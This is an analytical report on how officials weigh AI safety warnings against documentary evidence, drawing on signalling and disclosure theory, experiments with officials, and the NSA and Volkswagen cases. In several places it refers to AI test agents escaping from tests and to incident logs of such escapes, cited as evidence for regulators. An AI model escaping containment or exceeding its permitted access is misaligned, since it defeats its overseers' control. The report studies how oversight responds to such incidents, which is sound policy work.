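A probability does not tell an official what to do. For that she also needs to know what acting would cost and what loss it would avoid. If she acts, she pays the cost for certain. If she does not, she should expect to lose the probability of danger times the loss. She should therefore act when

probability of danger > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided

Suppose that ordering a stop to the tests would cost $3 billion in delays and avoid a $10 billion loss if the testing is dangerous. The order is then justified if the probability of danger is above 30 per cent. The resignation alone brings her estimate to only 9.5 per cent, while the authenticated log takes it past 30 per cent and so justifies the order. The doubtful log is not enough by itself, but with the resignation it brings her estimate to 34 per cent. A statement too weak to justify the order alone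 can therefore still change the decision when a record has already raised her estimate most of the way to the threshold.

If the loss is $100 billion, the threshold is 3 per cent. She should have acted at 5 per cent, before anyone resigned or leaked anything, so she needed neither disclosure.

Part of the dispute over AI warnings is therefore about stakes rather than evidence. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction will have a threshold for acting near zero, and may be baffled that others are waiting for documents. When Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would lose the United States its lead over China, he was making a claim about the harm from acting, which nobody could refute with an incident log. Officials can also disagree about whether an order would work. If it would prevent only half of the $10 billion loss, the threshold doubles to 60 per cent, and the probability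 is just below that even with the authenticated log.

The same official will have a different threshold for each level of the response scale. A letter to a company takes a few hours of staff time, while a halt to training could cost billions. If she starts at 5 per cent, the resignation raises her estimate to 9.5 per cent, so it should change her decision only about actions with thresholds between those two figures. The authenticated log raises her estimate to 57 per cent, so it should change her decision about any action with a threshold between 5 and 57 per cent. This would explain why statements tend to produce responses low on the scale, although the president's opposition would also explain the low response in September.

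A resignation can also make it more worthwhile to look for records. Suppose the threshold is still 30 per cent, and a demand for documents would turn up the authenticated log with the same probabilities as before, 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it is not. At a belief of 5 per cent, the demand has a 2.5 per cent chance of exposing real danger, which would save $10 billion, and a 4.4 per cent chance of leading her to issue the $3 billion order, whether or not the danger is real. The demand is therefore worth $250 million minus $132 million, or $118 million. After the resignation, it is worth about $279 million. The resignation more than doubles what she should be willing to spend on the search, even though it does not justify the order.

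### Why conflicting interests make warnings vague

So far the official has only assigned probabilities to what people do, but people who want something from her choose their words with her reaction in mind. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that an informed person who sends such a message to a decision-maker in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies. They also proved that, under some further assumptions, the decision-maker does better the closer the two people's interests are. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in part of the proof, and the theorem stands.

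A small version of the model shows where the vagueness comes from. An engineer knows how dangerous a system is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the official considers every value equally likely. The official wants her response to match the danger, but the engineer wants it to be ten points stronger than that. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one they want.

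Suppose an engineer rates a risk from 0 to 100 and wants a response ten points stronger than the person he is warning would choose. If she took his numbers at face value, he would say 60 whenever he saw 50. She would learn to subtract ten, he would add more, and his numbers would become uninformative. At best, he could credibly send two messages. "Worrying" would mean anything above 30, and she would respond at 65, the middle of that range. "Fine" would mean anything below 30, and she would respond at 15. If he saw exactly 30, he would want a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he would gain nothing by misreporting. If he wanted a response only two points stronger than she did, he could credibly use five grades of warning. If the gap were 25 points or more, she would learn nothing from him.

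The interests of AI researchers and officials can conflict even though both want to avoid a catastrophe. A researcher who has a lower threshold for action will want a stronger response to the same facts, which is enough to produce the ten-point gap. An official who knows this may hear both "10 per cent" and "40 per cent" as meaning only that the researcher is very worried, so a precise estimate loses its precision even if the researcher was entirely honest.

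### What giving up money proves

Coxon's resignation post, as Axios quoted it, included the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt." That sentence alone is weak evidence of sincerity, because a marketer would write it too. Giving up equity is a costly signal, which is more believable because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it.

The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. An amount of education *y* costs the less able workers *y* and the more able ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1, so the less able will not meet it if it is above 1, and the more able will if it is below 2. A requirement between 1 and 2 therefore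 separates the two groups perfectly, even though the education teaches them nothing in this example. If education cost both groups the same, either everyone or nobody would get it.

For a resignation, the two groups are people who believe their own warning and people who don't. Spence counts psychological losses as well as financial ones, and someone who thinks the company may destroy the world probably minds less about losing its shares. Spence also notes that people who appear in a market often can build a reputation for honesty, while those who appear rarely rely on what they give up to send the signal. Most employees resign in protest only once, so their sacrifice takes the place of that reputation.

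Coxon's forfeited equity is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was correct, because someone sincere but wrong would give up the same shares. Spence makes a similar point about jobs, where a signal can be easier to acquire for people with one kind of ability but not for people with another.

The worked example gives an idea of how much weaker proof of sincerity is as evidence. Suppose that 0.1 of both resignation figures comes from people with a grudge or a book to sell, who would resign publicly whatever the truth. If resigning required a sacrifice big enough to deter all of them, the 0.6 would fall to 0.5 and the 0.3 to 0.2. The ratio would rise from 2 to 2.5, so perfect proof of sincerity would raise the official's belief by about two percentage points, from 9.5 per cent to 11.6.

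Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. His sacrifice therefore supported a forecast, which outsiders could not check against any past event.

Some of the risks of making a disclosure depend on whether it is true. An employee who testifies under oath that a particular log exists, and gives its date, risks much more if the log does not exist. Her testimony is therefore better evidence than a vaguer claim backed by a larger financial sacrifice.

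### When silence is bad news

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two families, cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. In verifiable disclosure, people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A company that holds test records is in roughly this position if forging them would be a crime.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the main result with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples and know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six. Buyers will pay only the lowest price consistent with what he says, so he may as well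 tell the whole truth. This is true even if he is a monopolist, so the result doesn't depend on competition.

Milgrom reached the same conclusion for what he called persuasion games, and one of his examples was a regulated firm facing its regulator. The regulator's best policy is extreme scepticism. If a developer announces that its agents escaped from a test "fewer than 50 times", the regulator should assume they escaped 49 times.

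In such a world, an official would hardly need whistleblowers. A law against lying would be enough, and a law requiring companies to publish their results would add nothing, because they would publish them anyway. But companies do keep safety records to themselves, and not everyone assumes the worst when they do, which suggests that at least one of the assumptions is false.

### Why officials often cannot assume the worst

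In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that their firms could release at no cost. One of his answers was that investors do not know whether managers have such information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

A simple version fits the official's problem. Let *q* be the probability that the developer has run a certain safety test. Developers that ran it and passed publish the result, and those that failed keep quiet. A dangerous developer is then always silent, and a safe one is silent only if it never ran the test, which has probability 1 − *q*. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore

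1 ÷ (1 − *q*)

If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer ran the test, the ratio is 2, and silence should worry her as much as the alarmed resignation did. If she is 90 per cent sure that it ran the test, the ratio is 10 and her belief rises to 34 per cent, which is enough to justify the order to stop even though she has seen no results. If she is 99 per cent sure, her belief rises to 84 per cent.

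An insider who says only "they ran that test in May, and there is a report" can therefore change beliefs much more than one who gives a general warning. The statement discloses no record, but it raises *q*, so the company's silence now counts heavily against it. The formula also implies that a developer that expects to fail a test has an incentive not to run it, or to keep outsiders from knowing whether it did. A rule that every developer must run the test removes the excuse that there may be no result to disclose, even if the rule does not require anyone to publish the results.

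Managers may also release information they had been withholding when investors learn bad news from another source. Jung and Kwon (1988) studied this case in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Managers may release the information if it shows that things are not as bad as investors now fear. A leak can therefore bring out more than the leaked pages, because the company may publish the rest in its own defence. It has no such reason to publish if the rest would make matters worse.

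Silence is also hard to interpret if a company has a legitimate reason for it. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, showed that managers disclose selectively when disclosing some of what they know would harm the firm. AI developers can argue that releasing many of their records would be harmful because it might help a competitor copy a method or an attacker exploit a weakness. A safe developer and a dangerous one may therefore redact the same paragraph. An outside evaluator such as METR can help by reading the redacted material and reporting whether it changes the conclusion.

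Grossman's argument also depends on claims being easy to check. A buyer can weigh a diamond, but a doctor who claims to be the best at treating ulcers might be unable to prove it to a patient without medical training. Much of what AI companies say about their safety culture, and much of what their critics say, is closer to the doctor's claim. For such cases Grossman suggested a warranty. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, since anyone can see a breakdown. A developer could likewise accept liability for damage, but the promise would mean little for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

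Finally, the official has limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many facts, and found that the seller will show the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that the rest are no better than the weakest fact shown. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a leaker who wants to alarm the official. If he could have chosen any three pages from a thousand, she should assume that the other 997 are no more alarming than the mildest of the three. If the company replies with its own three most reassuring pages, she knows roughly what range the rest of the file falls in. But she has to remember that both sides chose their pages, and real officials, who depart from this model in many ways, may forget.

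## Experiments and statistics on how officials use evidence

Researchers have tested how officials use evidence, mostly by giving mayors, councillors, aid officials or military officers some information and recording how their beliefs or choices changed. Few of these experiments concern AI and none used a leaked log, so they apply to AI disclosures only by analogy. They show how much officials respond to information they can check, and which officials don't respond.

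### Brazilian mayors and a tax letter

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments at conventions of a national association of municipalities in Brazil. Their paper, *How Research Affects Policy*, provides some of the best evidence that information changes what governments do.

The larger experiment involved the mayors of 1,818 municipalities. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities used reminder letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by about 10 percentage points.

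The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, and just misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Most invited mayors also stayed away, so an invitation added only about four municipalities in every hundred. But tax officials' answers showed about the same effect as the mayors' answers, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just telling interviewers what they wanted to hear.

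The experiment has a more serious gap for comparing records with statements, because no group of mayors received a recommendation without research behind it. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that such a recommendation to send the letters would have worked as well. The letters were also cheap and uncontroversial, and were expected to bring in money. A senator deciding whether to restrict a large company based on an incident log has a much harder choice.

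The second experiment measured beliefs by asking 764 officials, about half of them mayors, to guess how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their municipality. Most of the officials then learned the result of a real study. On average they moved about a third of the way from their guess to the study's result, so an official who had guessed 0.6 and read 0.3 would end up at about 0.5. But about 28 per cent did not move at all, and 15 per cent moved in the wrong direction. Rounding may explain part of this, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

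The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not as much more as the difference in size justified. Under standard assumptions, a study with 1,420 participants deserved about 11 times as much weight, relative to the official's own guess, as one with 130. Officials gave it 1.8 times as much. If they treat disclosures the same way, they will recognise that an authenticated log is better evidence than an anonymous account but underestimate how much better.

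Officials in the United States also seem to care about some marks of quality and not others. Nakajima (2021) found that state and local education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational research, even though observational research is usually weaker evidence of cause and effect. They apparently judged a study partly by whether it was about their own problem. By that standard, a log from the company a committee is investigating would count for more than a forecast about AI in general, however well reasoned the forecast was.

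### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

An incident log is usually bad news about AI, which many officials hope will bring growth, so it matters whether officials discount bad news. Experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, recruited 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. Only about a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme, saw invented results from two studies, and then assigned the probabilities again. They gave more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias in Brazil and did not find it.

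Vivalt and Coville also found that participants paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was, although this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. In a simulation, a person with both biases who read six studies judged the programme about 9 per cent more effective than the evidence justified. The person was also too sure of this estimate, with a 95 per cent range 2.2 percentage points wide instead of 3.2.

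Uncertainty did affect how participants allocated money. They divided a real sum among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide margins of error around the results for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. An official who receives a frightening but uncertain warning about AI might likewise try to find out more before doing anything else, which on the response scale means an inquiry.

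### Danish councillors and a simple table

The experiments described so far asked officials about programmes that few of them felt strongly about. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) chose a subject that Danish politicians constantly argue about: whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services. They emailed every city councillor in Denmark, and 954 (39 per cent) took part.

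In one experiment, councillors saw a table of parents' satisfaction with two schools. At one school 47 of 56 parents were satisfied, and at the other 107 of 139. The first school has the higher rate, 84 per cent against 77, but the second has more satisfied parents, so a reader who compares only the counts will pick the wrong one. A parallel experiment was about road maintenance. When the labels were neutral, such as "School A" and "School B", about three-quarters of councillors chose correctly.

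The result changed when the labels were "public" and "private". Among councillors whose views the figures most supported, 84 to 98 per cent read the table correctly, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views the figures most contradicted. The gap was as large as 51 percentage points, though the question had one right answer and needed only a little arithmetic. Three of the four comparisons with neutral labels were statistically significant, and the fourth pointed the same way.

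The researchers expected more evidence to help. In a third experiment, they showed councillors the success rates of two rehabilitation providers for one, three or five kinds of injury, with the same provider ahead every time. When the private provider was ahead, the gap in correct answers between the councillors most in favour of private provision and those most against it grew from 28 points with one kind of injury to 50 points with five. This was mainly because supporters of private provision got better at identifying the more successful provider, while opponents hardly changed. When the public provider was ahead, the gap grew by about as much, but the change was not statistically significant. These results are not enough to conclude that more evidence backfires.

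Two members of the team, Dahlmann and Petersen, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they write that few politicians, at least in Denmark, can stay credible if they keep denying unambiguous evidence. They believe such evidence eventually affects politicians' attitudes, but their experiments lasted minutes and could not test for a long-run effect.

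Even a large number of logs may therefore do little to move a politician who already believes that AI companies can police themselves, and may mostly give better arguments to politicians who already disagree. Congress may distort the evidence less than the councillors in the Danish survey did. In September 2026 both American parties had members who wanted AI regulation, so a member's view of it probably depended less on party loyalty than a Danish councillor's view of private schools did. A committee also has staff, and opponents who will point out a misreading, while each councillor answered alone about figures that the researchers had said were invented. Neither advantage is guaranteed to last, and if the parties take opposite sides on AI, their members may read the same log as differently as the councillors read the table.

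### Putting a number on a danger

Evan Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10 per cent, though he could have warned of "a serious risk" instead. American intelligence agencies have long preferred words to numbers, partly because they worry that a number would make a guess look scientific and push leaders into rash action.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested that fear on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers at about the rank of colonel. The officials read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, while others read that there was a 65 per cent chance. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the operation and for waiting for more information.

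Both groups were, on average, more willing to wait when they read numbers instead of words. In a group of 199 who read only the hostage case, average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers, while support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. In the main group of 208, who read three different cases, numbers increased officials' support for waiting but had almost no effect on their support for acting.

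A number may therefore lead an official to ask for more information, which fits Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI, which mentioned the 10 per cent estimate. But the comparison with AI is loose. The officers were judging a risky operation, and waiting was the cautious choice. With AI, people disagree about whether it is more cautious to wait for evidence or to stop development until it arrives. Both groups of officers also received the same estimate from the same analysts, so the experiment compared two ways of making a statement and did not test whether officials respond differently to a statement and a documentary record.

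Friedman and colleagues also found a drawback to using numbers. When officials made their own estimates, those who had to use percentages were more overconfident than those who could use words, and the effect was strongest among the worst estimators. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied how 1,894 national security officials judged uncertainty and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

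Officers can learn from being wrong about ordinary events, but nobody can score an estimate of human extinction in time to learn from it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts on various risks, including AI, spent months exchanging arguments with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events. The two groups' views moved only a little closer. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

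The tournament shows the difficulty facing an official who hears only estimates, although it was not designed to study what persuades officials. Two groups that an official would have good reason to listen to still differed by a factor of eight after far more discussion than any committee hearing allows. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT's release and four years before the break-ins of 2026, so the participants had few records of real incidents to argue about. It is unknown whether such records would have narrowed the gap.

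AI experts disagree among themselves too. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the research may make experts worried, or experts who are already worried may seek it out. A survey taken at a single time cannot show which explanation is right, and the answer matters to an official deciding whose estimate to trust.

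### What happens to tips

Regulators of other industries have received warnings from insiders for decades, far more than they can follow up. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to figures cited in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). That is about one award for every 530 tips. A team of 30 to 50 people sorts through the tips.

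The ratio understates how useful tips are. More than half of that year's tips came from just two people. Awards usually relate to tips from earlier years, and the SEC pays them only when a case brings in more than $1 million in penalties. A tip can also help an investigation without earning an award. The Financial Conduct Authority, the SEC's rough equivalent in Britain, publishes a more useful breakdown. It separates reports that led to significant action, such as enforcement, from those that led to lesser steps or only informed its work. Only a small share of reports lead to significant action.

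The SEC advises whistleblowers that it is more likely to investigate a tip that is specific, timely and credible, such as one that names the people involved, describes particular transactions or points to non-public documents. This advice comes from the people who read the tips, but it does not measure how much each feature helps. The advice implies that pointing to a document helps a tip even if the whistleblower does not hand it over.

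Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, who have studied whistleblowing since the 1980s, proposed in 1995 that whistleblowers are more likely to stop wrongdoing if they have convincing evidence. They also listed other influences, including the whistleblower's credibility and power, the support of whoever receives the complaint, and how much the organisation depends on the wrongdoing. If they are right, a document helps less when a company's whole business depends on the practice it exposes. An AI developer's business may depend almost that much on its release schedule.

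To learn what a whistleblower office for AI should look like, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

At least 90 per cent of these whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90 per cent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Half first reported it internally, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported it to someone outside. The OpenAI employees whose emails to executives later reached The New York Times fit this pattern, whoever passed the emails on. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

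These cases cannot show whether inside knowledge and documents help a tip succeed, because the sample contains only tips that succeeded, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Suppose that 27 of the 30 whistleblowers had documents (an invented figure, since the published findings are about matters such as motives and retaliation). If 90 per cent of failed whistleblowers also had documents, then documents made no difference, but if only 30 per cent did, documents probably mattered a great deal. The sample cannot show which is true, and data on failed tips are hard to collect because they seldom become public.

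The sample also favours famous cases. Only 13 per cent of its whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to named people making better news stories. Documents may make better stories too, in which case whistleblowers who had them would be common on lists of notable cases even if regulators paid documents no special attention.

### A comparison still to be made

The experiments show that checkable information can change officials' beliefs and, when a policy change is cheap and popular, their policies. They give less support to the claim that records work better than statements, because none compared officials who received a record with officials who heard the same conclusion from a credible person without the record.

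Research on officials and AI has mostly measured their opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, which can show what officials thought but not what would change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measures how people's ratings of the risk changed after a talk at Harvard in March 2026, but its subjects were members of the public who had chosen to attend.

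In an experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, thousands of American state legislators received emails about AI policy, some built around a story and others around expert information. The stories engaged legislators about as well as the expert information did. This gives reason not to assume that a more rigorous message will do better, but the experiment measured engagement, such as clicking on a link, and the expert information was not a record of anything that had gone wrong.

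No known experiment has compared records with statements about a catastrophic risk from AI. Such an experiment could randomly assign officials to four groups and give them material about an invented AI company.

| Group | What the official reads |
|---|---|
| A | A researcher's resignation post, with a 10 per cent estimate of catastrophe |
| B | The researcher's account of one escape by a test agent, with times and names but no record |
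| C | The log of the same escape, which an outside evaluator has authenticated |
| D | The log and the resignation post together |

Comparing only A with C would be misleading, because a log is both more specific than a resignation post and easier to check. Group B separates the effects of these two differences. If B responded as strongly as C, the detail would explain the response, and whistleblowers could achieve as much by testifying as by leaking. Comparing C with D would show whether a personal warning adds anything once officials have the log.

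Each official would estimate the danger before and after reading, then choose a level on the response scale. The researchers should ask about attitudes to AI regulation several weeks earlier, so that those questions do not prime the later answers. Baekgaard and colleagues could not rule out such priming in their survey. Half of each group should also read a reply from the company, since real officials nearly always hear one.

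The experiment would need more than 1,400 officials, about 360 in each of four groups. That would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups if 30 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other would demand documents from the company. Congress, with 535 voting members, is too small. There are about 7,400 state legislators, so roughly one in five would have to take part, which is well below the Danish response rate but ambitious for a survey of American politicians. Legislative staff would be easier to recruit, and they do much of the reading.

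Choosing "enforcement" on a form commits the respondent to nothing, so a field experiment like the one in Brazil would be more convincing. An association of state legislators could send some members a briefing based on a published incident report and others a briefing based on researchers' warnings, then count the letters, hearings and bills that followed over two years. This would work for public comments and inquiries, which a legislator can make alone. A binding rule needs a majority, and an experiment with only fifty state legislatures could detect only a very large effect. Evidence for the upper levels of the scale has to come from what governments did in real cases.

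## Past regulatory cases with and without documents

Most official responses to AI disclosures are unfinished, but older cases outside AI have concluded. In four of them, someone warned of a problem, and on a known date officials received evidence they could check. The cases concern American phone-record surveillance, Volkswagen's diesel cars, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the chemical PFOA. Responses took from sixteen months to twenty-three years, and Madoff's regulator never caught him.

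### The same claim about phone records in 2006 and 2013

In May 2006 USA Today reported that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the American government, had a huge database of Americans' phone records. It showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The author Studs Terkel and other prominent Chicagoans sued AT&T for handing over their records.

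In *Terkel v. AT&T Corp* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois accepted that the plaintiffs needed to know whether AT&T had taken part in the programme and had no other way to find out. But the government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep information out of court if disclosure would harm national security. The plaintiffs answered that the programme was no longer secret, citing several newspaper reports. In one, five unnamed members of the congressional intelligence committees said that officials had told them of AT&T's role. Judge Matthew Kennelly called the reports "unconfirmed speculation" because he could not tell whether their sources had reliable knowledge. An admission by the government or AT&T could have changed his mind, but neither had made one. He dismissed the case despite the objection of the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties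 group, that AT&T should not escape accountability for a programme that was already widely discussed.

The programme did exist, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually sits in secret, had approved it two months before Kennelly ruled. The court did so under section 215 of the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks.

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, knew how the government had secretly interpreted section 215 of the Patriot Act because he sat on the Intelligence Committee. On 26 May 2011, as the Senate prepared to extend the section for four years, he warned his colleagues that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned of the interpretation. *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2011) describes four past scandals but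 gives no facts about the programme he had in mind. In a July 2013 speech, *Sen. Ron Wyden on NSA Spying*, he explained that Senate rules on classified information had barred him from giving specifics. He had also drafted an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the government's interpretation, but the Senate never let him offer it (Federation of American Scientists, 2011). The extension passed on the day of his 2011 speech by 72 votes to 23.

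Testimony from former insiders did no better in court. In July 2012 three former NSA employees, William Binney, Thomas Drake and Kirk Wiebe, gave declarations under penalty of perjury in a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had brought against the agency. They said the NSA had, or would soon have, the ability to store most of the electronic communications passing through its American intercept centres. Binney estimated that there were at least 10 such centres and possibly more than 20. The lawsuit ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

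The best-known refusal was the Supreme Court's February 2013 decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. It concerned a different power, section 702, which lets the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that it would pick up their conversations with foreign contacts. The justices held, five to four, that they had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because a future injury had to be "certainly impending".

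The majority listed five things that would all have to happen. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this power over its others, win the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications and catch the plaintiffs' own messages in the process. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened (an invented figure), the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent, which is far from certain but might still worry a cautious person. The plaintiffs had also taken expensive precautions to keep their conversations private, a sign that their fear was sincere. The majority gave this no weight because it held that people cannot create a right to sue by spending money to guard against a hypothetical harm.

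On 5 June 2013, The Guardian published a surveillance court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The order required the phone company Verizon to hand over its call records "on an ongoing daily basis". The government acknowledged that the order was part of a wider programme. Six days after publication, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit held that the plaintiffs "need not speculate", because the government's own orders showed that it had collected their records.

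Terkel's case resembles the ACLU's more closely than Amnesty's does, since Terkel and the ACLU both challenged the collection of phone records. Terkel sued a company and the ACLU sued officials, but in both cases the plaintiffs first had to establish that the collection was happening, and seven years of press reports, warnings and testimony had not done that. The government's acknowledgement mattered as well as the leak. If officials had refused to say whether the leaked order was genuine, a judge as strict as Kennelly might have treated it as one more unconfirmed report.

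### Why the phone-record order took two years to change the law

The order allowed the plaintiffs to take their case to court, but they lost at first when a district judge dismissed the ACLU's suit in December 2013. In January 2014 President Obama limited analysts to searching a suspect's contacts and those contacts' contacts, and required a judge to approve each number they started from. That month the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The House passed a weakened reform bill in May. In November a stronger bill won 58 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to proceed.

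The Second Circuit ruled the NSA's bulk collection programme unlawful on 7 May 2015 but did not order the agency to stop it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, called the decision "mostly symbolic" because section 215 would expire within weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection*, Congress had to choose whether to let the section lapse, renew it unchanged or amend it to limit the programme.

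After Edward Snowden's 2013 leak, Congress amended the law that the NSA had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Under the USA FREEDOM Act, which Obama signed on 2 June 2015, the phone companies keep the records and the government needs the surveillance court's approval to search them. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Effect in Action* (2015), the Act gave the executive branch 180 days to wind down the bulk collection. The surveillance court let it continue in the meantime. Collection ended on 29 November, the date given in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement* (2015) that August, almost thirty months after the leak.

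Section 215's expiry date allows a second comparison. Congress had included one from the start and had renewed the section seven times. In 2011, after a senator's warning, Congress renewed it for four years without ending bulk collection. In 2015, after the order had become public, Congress refused to renew the section again unless bulk collection ended. Other things had changed in those four years, including the court ruling, but that ruling was a result of the leak.

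Many officials already knew what the order revealed. The surveillance court had renewed the programme 41 times by February 2015, mostly before anyone outside government had seen an order. Before the 2011 vote, senators could read a classified summary, though by Wyden's account many members of Congress had no idea how the executive branch read the law. Publication informed voters and gave them grounds to hold officials responsible. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden had asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper had answered "No, sir". From June, anyone could compare that answer with the order. A record can therefore move officials to act without changing their beliefs, by making inaction politically riskier.

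The programme was also easy to give up. The oversight board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The day after the Verizon order appeared, newspapers published slides on how the NSA used section 702 to obtain data from internet companies. The slides were as genuine as the order and also came from Snowden. But the board judged the section 702 programme valuable, and Congress renewed it in 2018 and again in 2024.

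### Volkswagen's sixteen months

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Grounds for suspicion appeared first in Europe, where the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars of several makes emitted two to four times the legal limit on ordinary routes. The excess could have had an innocent explanation, since laboratory tests are gentler than real driving.

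The American evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. They put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove one of them from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. In May 2014 they reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third mostly complied. They accused nobody of cheating and called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, although the first two were Volkswagens.

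The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits these findings with prompting the official investigation. The board, which regulates air quality in the state, had its own laboratory and could buy or borrow the same models. It repeated the measurements and found the same problem. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and the board could test every explanation the company offered. In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled the cars to update their software, but when the board tested updated cars, they still emitted too much.

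The regulators could also make Volkswagen answer. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which cannot certify a car with a "defeat device", meaning software or hardware that weakens the emission controls in normal driving. The EPA and the California board made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device, VW responds*.

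According to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, nearly half a million cars had software that recognised an emissions test and switched on controls that did not work in regular use. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September 2015. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that emissions were up to 40 times the standard and that, a week after the notice, the agency announced it would screen for such devices. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, in addition to a 2016 settlement of up to $14.7 billion.

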